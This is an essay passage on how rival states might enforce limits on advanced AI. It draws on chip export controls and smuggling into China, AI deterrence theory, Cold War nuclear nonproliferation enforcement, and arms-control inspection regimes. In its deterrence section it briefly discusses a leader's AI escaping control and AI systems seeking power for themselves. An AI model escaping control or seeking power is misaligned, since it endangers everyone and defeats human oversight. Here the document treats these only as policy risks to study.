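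Critics object that Washington could threaten or reward the coalition's members one at a time until enough of them left. American chip policy already works this way. Under the export rule of November 2026, officials reviewing licence applications consider how well the destination country enforces its own export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Commerce Department will also consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. A government that depends on American chips, trade or military protection would find such threats hard to ignore.

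Supporters have granted that the first version of the proposal didn't deal with this problem. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, and think governments would hold firm if they believed a race would at best end in permanent domination by one superpower. But a government afraid enough to resist American pressure would probably stay in without much threat of punishment. A less convinced government would have to fear the coalition's penalties more than Washington's to stay, which seems unlikely while the coalition is small.

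Sanctions would also have to start well before a superpower believes it is close to superintelligence. Supporters of the plan accept that after that point, the superpower may tolerate enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory. But the danger is less obvious at that earlier stage, so members have less reason to pay for sanctions.

### Export controls by one state and its allies

Since 2022, the United States has been trying a simpler method, denying advanced chips to China, its main rival. China doesn't have to agree, and most other countries don't have to take part. Denying chips can replace an agreement only if China can't smuggle, rent or buy enough of them to build frontier models, and can't make its own in time.

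*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers took chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI found evidence for nearly 300,000 in indictments and press investigations alone.

Trade records are consistent with servers being smuggled from Malaysia to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch could have innocent causes, but in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he believed smugglers were moving machines containing Nvidia chips, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

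Export controls depend heavily on companies that make money from the sales. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, people linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Bangkok and had them shipped to China. The firm was supposedly building data centres in Thailand, but officials say it lacked the space for that many machines and that Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow in a friendly country are not alarming. Manufacturers often leave inspections of buyers to their local sales staff, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

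Renting gave Chinese companies a legal route to the same chips. They lease about 65 percent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The November rule requires a licence for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). One H100 provides 15,824 of these units, so the limit is about 760 H100-equivalents. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or more processors, which is far above the limit. The rule counts linked data centres together, so companies can't avoid it by splitting one job between buildings.

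The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates. The United States began with control over the chips' design, but now also needs the cooperation of the countries they pass through. The policy, which it announced alone, now involves a coalition, though several members take part under pressure.

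The United States has also loosened its own controls. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Trump administration approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Each of these chips is at least as fast as an H100, so the approved shipments amount to more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025.

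Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October before halting them. The approvals still show a weakness of enforcement by one state, because Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for the sales, the government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue, and no ally had a veto.

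Huang has long objected that the controls encourage China to develop competing chips. If he is right, the controls will slowly destroy the chokepoint they depend on, and with it the leverage any later agreement would need. Huawei's latest AI chip, the 950PR, performs between an H100 and an H200, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese developer DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei's chips.

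Defenders of the controls reply that China can't make enough AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will stay three to four years behind through 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the 2026 figure at about 4 percent even if Huawei makes two million chips that year, and expects it to fall to 2 percent in 2027.

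SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculates that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of processor dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for Huawei. But a die is only the bare processor, and Epoch AI finds that the shortage is in the high-bandwidth memory it needs. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. South Korea would therefore be one of the most important members of the coalition, because two of the three leading memory makers are based there.

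Comparing national totals can mislead, even though defenders of export controls are probably right about the size of the gap. A country with 4 percent of Nvidia's output can't serve as many users or run as many experiments as the United States, but it may still be able to train one very dangerous model. The median estimate for smuggled chips is more than six times the number needed for a 100,000-processor training run. Export controls can slow a rival and raise its costs, but they are a poor defence against a danger that depends on the weakest member.

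Export controls can slow a rival's AI development without subjecting it to oversight. The reported conditions on the H200 licences cover national security and the US government's share of the revenue, but not safety tests of the models that buyers train. Washington could offer chips in exchange for such tests, but China would have to agree to them, so controls alone would no longer substitute for a deal.

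### Deterrence without an agreement

Rival states might restrain each other through fear alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a superpower couldn't tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone's survival, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

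On this view, an attempt to win the race outright is dangerous even if it fails. In one of their scenarios, a crash programme by the American government pulls ahead of China without producing superintelligence. The balance of power barely changes, but Beijing treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

The larger the prize, the more reliable the threat must be. In the game between two developers, each side got 3 if both held back, and one that raced alone got 4. Suppose the rival has a probability q of stopping the project, which leaves the racer with 1. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − q) + q, which is less than 3 if q is above one third. If winning is worth 10 instead of 4, q must be above about 78 percent. A government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent supremacy will be very hard to deter.

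Decision-makers also have to know about the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence works only if the important ones already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to hear about it. They expect any balance based on deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project requires. If projects become smaller, rivals will find them harder to detect and stop.

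*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical argument that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AI. Suppose that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy with probability π and wins a prize V. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D, and the attempt costs I in either case. The attack is worthwhile only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 910 if the chance is one in ten. Waiting becomes safer for both sides as retaliation becomes more certain and destruction more severe.

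In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting doesn't keep a side safe. If the leader builds an AI that does what the leader wants, the other side loses everything and can't strike back. If the leader's AI escapes control, the disaster harms the side that waited as much as the side that raced. A worse disaster therefore doesn't make holding back more attractive the way a more destructive nuclear war does.

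This is a strong argument against relying on punishment after the fact, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind action before the project succeeds. Their case depends on a rival recognising a decisive project early enough and being able to stop it without starting a war, and neither is certain. Frontier developers train new models all the time, so it may be difficult to tell a decisive training run from earlier ones. A government would therefore risk either attacking an ordinary commercial project on suspicion or waiting for proof until it was too late to act.

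Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't dismiss deterrence, since an unrestrained race carries its own risk of war and leaves less time for safety research. But they worry that states would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and can police rivals, which might make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves.

Deterrence requires only two or more states able to carry out the threat, and they need not belong to a coalition. But it can enforce very few of the rules that make up AI oversight. No government would risk a war because a foreign company had skipped a safety test or failed to report an incident, so threats that risk war are credible only against projects that a rival state sees as a danger to its survival.

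## How the superpowers enforced limits on the spread of nuclear weapons

Governments can enforce a rule abroad with threats well short of war, such as cutting off aid, fuel or military protection. Although they were enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union used such threats for decades to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. More than 30 states have explored building them and only nine have them now, according to *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of how efforts to limit their spread depend on the balance of power. Scholars disagree about why the superpowers cooperated and whether the limits can survive without their cooperation.

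### The treaty and its enforcers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). They promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Membership grew from 57 states at the end of 1970 to 191, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). A member may leave on three months' notice.

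Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance by comparing the nuclear material a state declares with what they find, a system known as safeguards. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's 35-nation board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. But the five recognised nuclear states each have a veto there, so the council can't punish a violator that one of them protects. States that export reactors, fuel and equipment can also enforce the limits by refusing to sell.

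For two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in practice visited only the sites that governments declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice. Nobody has caught a state cheating while it had a protocol in force, but a government that plans to cheat can decline to adopt one.

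Many governments were slow to accept even basic inspections. Members must bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of joining the treaty, but the average delay has been nearly ten years, according to Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*. In 1995 only 55 percent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force. National intelligence services, above all those of the United States, therefore did much of the detection.

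### Why two rivals shared the work

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two older explanations of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, arguing that neither works alone. One is that the treaty is a grand bargain that most countries accept because it benefits them. The other is that it is a cartel through which the superpowers keep a valuable weapon to themselves.

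In their theory, many states would rather do without nuclear weapons as long as others do too. These states comply willingly, but only if they expect someone to stop the few that want the weapons regardless. The superpowers can coerce those few, but doing so is a burden. Each would prefer that the other carry it, and might even gain a client by protecting a state that the other is pressing. They therefore have to act together, both to share the burden and to keep either from exploiting the other.

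As in Olson's theory of collective action, two superpowers can together enforce limits that neither would enforce alone, but in this case only if few states need coercing. Suppose each superpower would spend up to 10 units of effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and coercing one determined state takes 4. With three such states, a superpower would need 12 units alone but only 6 if the two split the effort. With six, each would need 12 even after splitting it, which is more than either would spend. Enforcement could then collapse quickly, because every visible failure gives willing states a reason to start their own programmes, which increases the effort coercion takes.

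Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states. They date it to the 1960s. Before then, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. The United States changed its mind because of its dealings with France, and the Soviet Union because of its dealings with China. Both allies were newly nuclear and less obedient.

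To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman documented how the superpowers cooperated to negotiate and enforce the treaty. They also built a data set of how each superpower reacted when states failed to join or comply. Their evidence includes joint responses to suspicious nuclear activity, pressure on states to accept the treaty, and each superpower's refusal to help states that wanted the bomb. The evidence supported the theory's predictions, and they concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. But the superpowers' reactions are only indirect evidence of that reduction, because they don't show how many states would have built weapons without the pressure.

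Whether a state joined the treaty willingly also depended partly on what the superpowers offered. Japan signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1976, after the Ford administration had reaffirmed that it would defend the country. Indonesia showed little interest in the treaty until it wanted nuclear power reactors, according to *Durable institution under fire?*.

Historians who reviewed the theory in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) accepted that the superpowers colluded but questioned the explanation. Leopoldo Nuti argues that trouble with France and China was not the main cause. He thinks the United States changed course because the Soviet Union had become able to strike it, which made stability more urgent than sharing nuclear weapons with allies. Moscow mainly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how earlier cooperation, such as the creation of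 the IAEA in the 1950s, fits a theory in which collusion began in the 1960s.

The dispute bears on whether Washington and Beijing could enforce similar limits on AI. If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals may start to cooperate once they see the technology weaken their hold on their own allies. On Nuti's account, the leader must first feel vulnerable to its rival, which is less likely while many in Washington believe the United States can stay ahead.

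### South Korea and Taiwan

In the early 1970s the United States was improving relations with China and withdrawing from Vietnam, and South Korea began to doubt that Washington would keep defending it. South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in 1974 and negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials had worked out by 1975 that the programme existed. They feared that Japan might want its own weapons in response, and that Moscow or Beijing might offer North Korea nuclear support.

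The United States had a great deal of leverage over South Korea as its largest trading partner, its military protector, and a supplier of loans and nuclear technology. It threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts unless South Korea ratified the NPT, which it did in April 1975. The weapons programme continued, so the United States also threatened to withhold $225 million a year in military aid. It privately approached possible suppliers of nuclear equipment and leaked the story to newspapers, which put pressure on the South Korean government without publicly accusing an ally. South Korea suspended talks over the reprocessing plant in January 1976 and the weapons programme that December.

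Taiwan also stopped disputed nuclear activities under American pressure. In 1976 the IAEA found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium declarations, and Taiwan was seeking reprocessing technology for the second time. The American ambassador threatened to end nuclear, military and economic assistance.

The Soviet Union took little part in either episode, but it didn't interfere with the American pressure or offer either government another source of help. Soviet non-interference was enough because both governments depended so heavily on the United States. The episodes therefore support a weaker claim than joint enforcement, which is that one superpower can coerce a government if the other doesn't interfere, at least when that government is the first one's client.

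### South Africa's suspected test site

The superpowers worked together more directly in August 1977. A Soviet satellite had photographed what looked like preparations for an underground nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. On August 6 a Soviet diplomat in Washington delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asking President Carter to help stop the test. American satellites soon photographed the site too, and US intelligence thought it was probably meant for a nuclear test.

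Moscow had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and little means of pressing it, but Western governments had more. France was building South Africa's first nuclear power station, and the United States had agreed to enrich uranium for it. The United States, France, Britain and West Germany all demanded an explanation, and the French foreign minister warned publicly that a test would have grave consequences for relations. On August 23 Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test a nuclear explosive. The country abandoned the site and sealed the shafts.

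The Soviet Union made the discovery, and Western countries imposed most of the penalty. South Africa was not a member of the NPT, so the superpowers were enforcing the rule even against a state that had never accepted it. Moscow publicised the accusation within days. It also had a simpler reason to do so, because the discovery embarrassed Western countries that had helped South Africa's civilian nuclear programme.

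The joint warning prevented a South African test but didn't stop the country from building nuclear weapons. South African engineers later explained that they had planned a trial without a nuclear core, because they didn't yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb. South Africa went on to build six bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, as the Cold War ended and its government prepared to give up apartheid. The warning probably gained time and kept the programme hidden, which mattered because an open test might have encouraged other states to seek weapons.

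### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. The test showed that a country could use equipment bought for civilian purposes to make a bomb, and that exporters competing for sales could make this easier by attaching few conditions.

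Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, proposed that the main nuclear suppliers agree on common conditions for exports. After the Americans consulted Moscow, seven countries began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Because the group was separate from the NPT, it could include France, a major exporter that didn't join the treaty until 1992. The members agreed on guidelines for sensitive exports, such as equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

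Nuclear export controls are strong evidence that a small coalition can be enough to enforce limits. A handful of exporters could restrict what any buyer got, and some countries joined the NPT partly because staying outside made nuclear technology harder to import. The controls still required rivals to cooperate, because the Soviet Union could have sold whatever the West withheld. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated today. But a nuclear exporter could inspect a customer's reactor for decades, whereas a company that buys chips can train a model once and then copy it.

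The Nuclear Suppliers Group had less control over countries that bought parts piecemeal or got help from outside the group. Pakistan built its enrichment plants this way, and A. Q. Khan, who helped lead that work, admitted in 2004 to supplying enrichment equipment to Iran and others, according to CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026). Members also changed the rules for a country they wanted as a partner. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the requirement that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, although the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test.

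### Sanctions that work before anyone sees them

In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology under certain conditions. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found that such sanctions mostly failed against the countries they were imposed on, but that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons once the policy existed. Miller concludes that this deterrent effect largely explains why fewer states sought the weapons over time.

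Suppose that ten countries want a bomb, and that sanctions would harm eight of them more than the bomb would benefit them. Those eight never start a programme, while the other two start one and continue after sanctions are imposed. A researcher who looked only at cases where sanctions were imposed would count two failures and no successes, although the threat of sanctions had prevented eight programmes.

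Miller uses case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan to explain when the threat of sanctions can still stop a nuclear programme that has begun. The country must depend on the United States and must have underestimated the chance of sanctions when it started. Fewer countries should make that mistake as the sanctions policy becomes well known, so there should be fewer visible cases of sanctions stopping a programme.

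The fear of sanctions is hard to separate from other reasons for restraint. Countries that relied on American trade often relied on American troops too, and a government that trusts its protector has less need for a bomb. Still, Miller's finding is a reason not to judge chip controls only by the firms caught evading them, since the controls may have deterred other buyers from trying. The finding also implies that deterrence depends on reputation, so granting an exception may weaken future deterrence by more than it helps in the case at hand.

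### Violations that enforcers overlook or hide

Powerful states have not punished violations equally. Kaplow argues that they look at a violator's other commitments to judge whether it is dangerous and likely to change course. Kaplow estimated each state's support for nonproliferation from its membership in nuclear agreements, and found that states that appeared more supportive were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities when they sought weapons. This finding fits poorly with the view that breaking a promise is worse than never making one. Such leniency could also reward a government that signs agreements as cover for a weapons program.

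An enforcer sometimes has a reason to keep a violation secret. Publicity can embarrass a violator into stopping, but it can also alarm the violator's neighbours and make breaking the rule seem normal. Suppose an enforcer values each complying state at 1 and secrecy subtracts 0.2. One state has started a weapons programme and its neighbour has not, so hiding the violation is worth 0.8. Exposing it is worth 2 if publicity would make the violator stop. If the violator won't stop, exposure is worth 0 if the neighbour would copy it and 1 if the neighbour wouldn't. The enforcer therefore hides a violation only when it can't reverse it and expects others to follow.

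American policy towards Israel fits this reasoning. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that no pressure would make Israel give it up. Officials worried that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or their own weapons, and that countries elsewhere would refuse to join the new treaty. Kissinger argued that summer that public knowledge was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons.

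Declassified documents indicate that the United States concealed what it knew about nuclear weapons programmes in India, Pakistan and South Africa, and in Iraq before 1990. It exposed programmes in South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Argentina, North Korea, Libya and Algeria, and in Iraq after 1990. Friendship alone doesn't explain the difference, because South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection while India and Iraq were not allies.

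Pakistan is a harder case to interpret because Washington had other reasons to stay quiet. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, it needed Pakistan's help. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted by the historian Hal Brands in Maddux and Macdonald's forum). Moscow made similar exceptions. According to research cited by Nuti, it did not criticise India's test, partly because India could help to balance China.

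The harm from secrecy builds up over time. If other states know that the enforcer may hide violations, they can no longer take its silence as a sign that there are none, and some may arm themselves against programmes that don't exist. An international inspectorate that reports to many governments is less free to hide violations. The same problem could arise in AI if only one government sees the results of safety tests and has a reason to protect a company that fails them.

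### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. American officials proposed making withdrawal harder, so that a state couldn't collect civilian technology as a member and then leave to build a bomb. China and Russia didn't support the idea at the treaty's review conference in 2010, and it made little progress.

China and Russia backed several rounds of UN sanctions on North Korea, but that cooperation has since broken down, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. China began calling for sanctions relief in 2018 and has hindered new measures. Russia has relied on arms from North Korea and Iran for its war in Ukraine, and now resists pressure on both. North Korea and Iran can now turn to China and Russia to withstand the isolation that the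 two powers once helped impose.

The United States also undid an agreement with Iran that Russia and China had helped to negotiate. The 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent purity, and the Trump administration left it in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026.

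The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Although the agency had detected a violation and most of the board agreed, Russia and China can veto any sanctions, and an analyst quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the referral "an exercise in futility".

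The military strikes damaged or destroyed Iran's three main enrichment plants, but they also ended most inspections. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency doesn't know how much survived. Inspectors had to cancel a visit to another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, planned for the day the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

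In November Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while the United States was threatening to attack it. Russia and China took Iran's side in a joint statement, arguing that full inspections required an end to attacks and threats, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. An attack on known facilities can't remove material that the attacker can't find, and Iran now has another reason to hide what it has left. Supporters of the strikes can reply that inspectors had watched the stockpile grow without stopping it.

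### Whether the regime can outlast superpower cooperation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived a change in the balance of power when the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States then did most of the enforcement, while Russia usually cooperated or at least didn't obstruct it. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and no country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006. Most governments still seem to prefer a world with few nuclear weapons, and a country that started a weapons programme would risk alarming its neighbours even if the Security Council did nothing.

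Cooperation among the strongest states is now much weaker. China and Russia have helped to build reactors in countries that have not accepted the Additional Protocol, including Egypt, while the United States usually presses its own customers to adopt it. Buyers can therefore choose between suppliers with different rules. Bell and colleagues (2023) write that American influence is also shrinking, and they expect the United States to have to offer more for each nonproliferation deal and to find such deals harder to uphold.

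The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 failed to agree on a final text, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the talks failed even after negotiators removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance and concerns about North Korea. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and argues that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes. Members are still bound by the treaty, but the failure made it harder to believe that they would respond together to the next violation.

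It is too early to conclude that the regime can do without superpower cooperation. Nuclear programmes take years, and Russia largely stopped cooperating only after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A state that starts a programme because it no longer expects punishment might go undetected until the 2030s. The record so far suggests that enforcement can work even when some of the strongest powers do less than others, but that it becomes much less effective when one of them protects a violator.

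The equivalent for AI could be fairly modest. Washington and Beijing might agree not to supply chips or computing power to any third-country developer that the other had cut off for breaking a shared safety rule. They would not have to police the world together, and each would keep its own AI industry. A rule for their own developers would be harder to enforce, and the NPT offers little help there. The treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons while they stopped others from getting them, and it has never required the five recognised nuclear states to open their arsenals to inspectors.

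## How rival powers have checked each other's compliance with arms treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually let each other's inspectors into their missile bases, under separate treaties that limited their own weapons. No stronger country could enforce these treaties by threatening to withdraw aid and protection, as Washington could with South Korea. If one superpower suspected the other of cheating, it could complain, withhold its own cooperation, build more weapons or leave the treaty. The treaties therefore worked like the repeated game between two developers, and depended on each side being able to detect cheating by the other.

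### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rivals seldom limit their weapons, and fear of secret cheating is only part of the reason. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because of what else the inspectors would learn. Someone who searches a base for banned missiles also finds out how well it is defended and what other weapons it holds. Inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may therefore help the inspecting side win a war or an arms race.

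Suppose inspectors have a probability x of catching a violation. A state gains 6 if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses 4 if it is caught. Cheating brings no gain on average if 6(1 − x) ≤ 4x, so x must be at least 0.6.

The inspecting side must also prefer keeping the agreement to exploiting what it has learned. Suppose the agreement is worth 3 to it, and breaking the agreement to use the other side's secrets is worth 4x, where x is the level of inspection. Inspection is then safe up to x = 0.75, and both sides can accept any level from 0.6, the minimum needed to deter cheating, to 0.75. If the secrets are worth 6x instead, inspection is safe only up to 0.5, so no level is acceptable to both sides.

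A more tempting weapon makes agreement harder. If the payoff from successful cheating is 16 instead of 6, inspectors must catch at least 80 percent of violations, and that level of inspection is unsafe even when the secrets are worth only 4x. Satellites make agreement easier because they can detect cheating without anyone entering a base. If satellites catch 20 percent of violations and inspectors need to catch only another 40 percent, agreement is possible even when the secrets are worth 6x.

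Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible when inspection exposes no other secrets, no matter how tempting the weapon is. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats is no better off than one that arms openly without an agreement, and both sides save money by not arming.

Between the world wars, the great powers signed treaties in Washington and London that limited large warships without any inspections. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. No such treaty covered aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

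Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. It most closely guarded presidential palaces and the offices of a security service that both hid weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Handing inspections to an international body may therefore not be enough, since the inspected state has to believe that its enemies can't use that body to spy.

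But governments can exaggerate the danger inspections pose to their secrets, which makes the theory hard to test. A state that wants to keep arming has reason to accuse inspectors of spying. Soviet political leaders concluded in the mid-1980s that their generals had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a change in how the Soviet leadership judged the risk, but it also suggests that some earlier refusals had little to do with the balance of power.

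### What the inspectors could do

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first major limits on nuclear weapons without inspections. A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, when the United States thought it couldn't check compliance without entering Soviet facilities. By 1972 its satellites were good enough for it to sign the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I). The negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles because satellites could count these launchers but not the missiles inside them.

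Satellites alone were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. American negotiators at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. They dropped the demand after realising that the same right would let Soviet inspectors into American plants working on stealth technology and radar.

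The United States and the Soviet Union designed inspections under the INF Treaty to reveal as little as possible beyond compliance. The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both missiles left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the second stages differed in length. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists them as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25.

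Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the missile plant's gates day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and used an imaging device to check the length of the missile stage inside without revealing the rest of the design. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors watched a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, in the same way.

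Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each declared their missiles and sites, and each sent teams to check the other's counts. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, a quota that later fell to 15 and then 10. A joint commission handled disputes. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) counts 1,391 inspections by the time they ended in May 2001. The United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet side 1,846.

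The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which took effect in 1994, extended similar methods to long-range weapons. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under the new treaty, while Russia chose not to use its matching right to station inspectors, according to Arms Control Today's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

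New START replaced START I in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It dropped the permanent inspection teams at missile factories, and Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its Votkinsk plant. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* that expense and greater trust may explain the change. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side could make 18 inspections a year (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

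At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted the objects on its nose, which were covered to hide their design. If one missile in five carried extra warheads, ten such visits would have an 89 percent chance of exposing the cheating. If only one in fifty did, the chance would fall to 18 percent. With 1,550 warheads on each side, a few extra would hardly matter, so the two countries could tolerate the risk of missing small-scale cheating. A complete ban leaves less room for error, because a few hidden weapons could give a cheat an advantage that nobody else has.

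### How the treaties ended

The INF ban remained in force after its inspections stopped. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Even if inspections had continued, watching a single factory might not have exposed the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build the same kinds of weapons.

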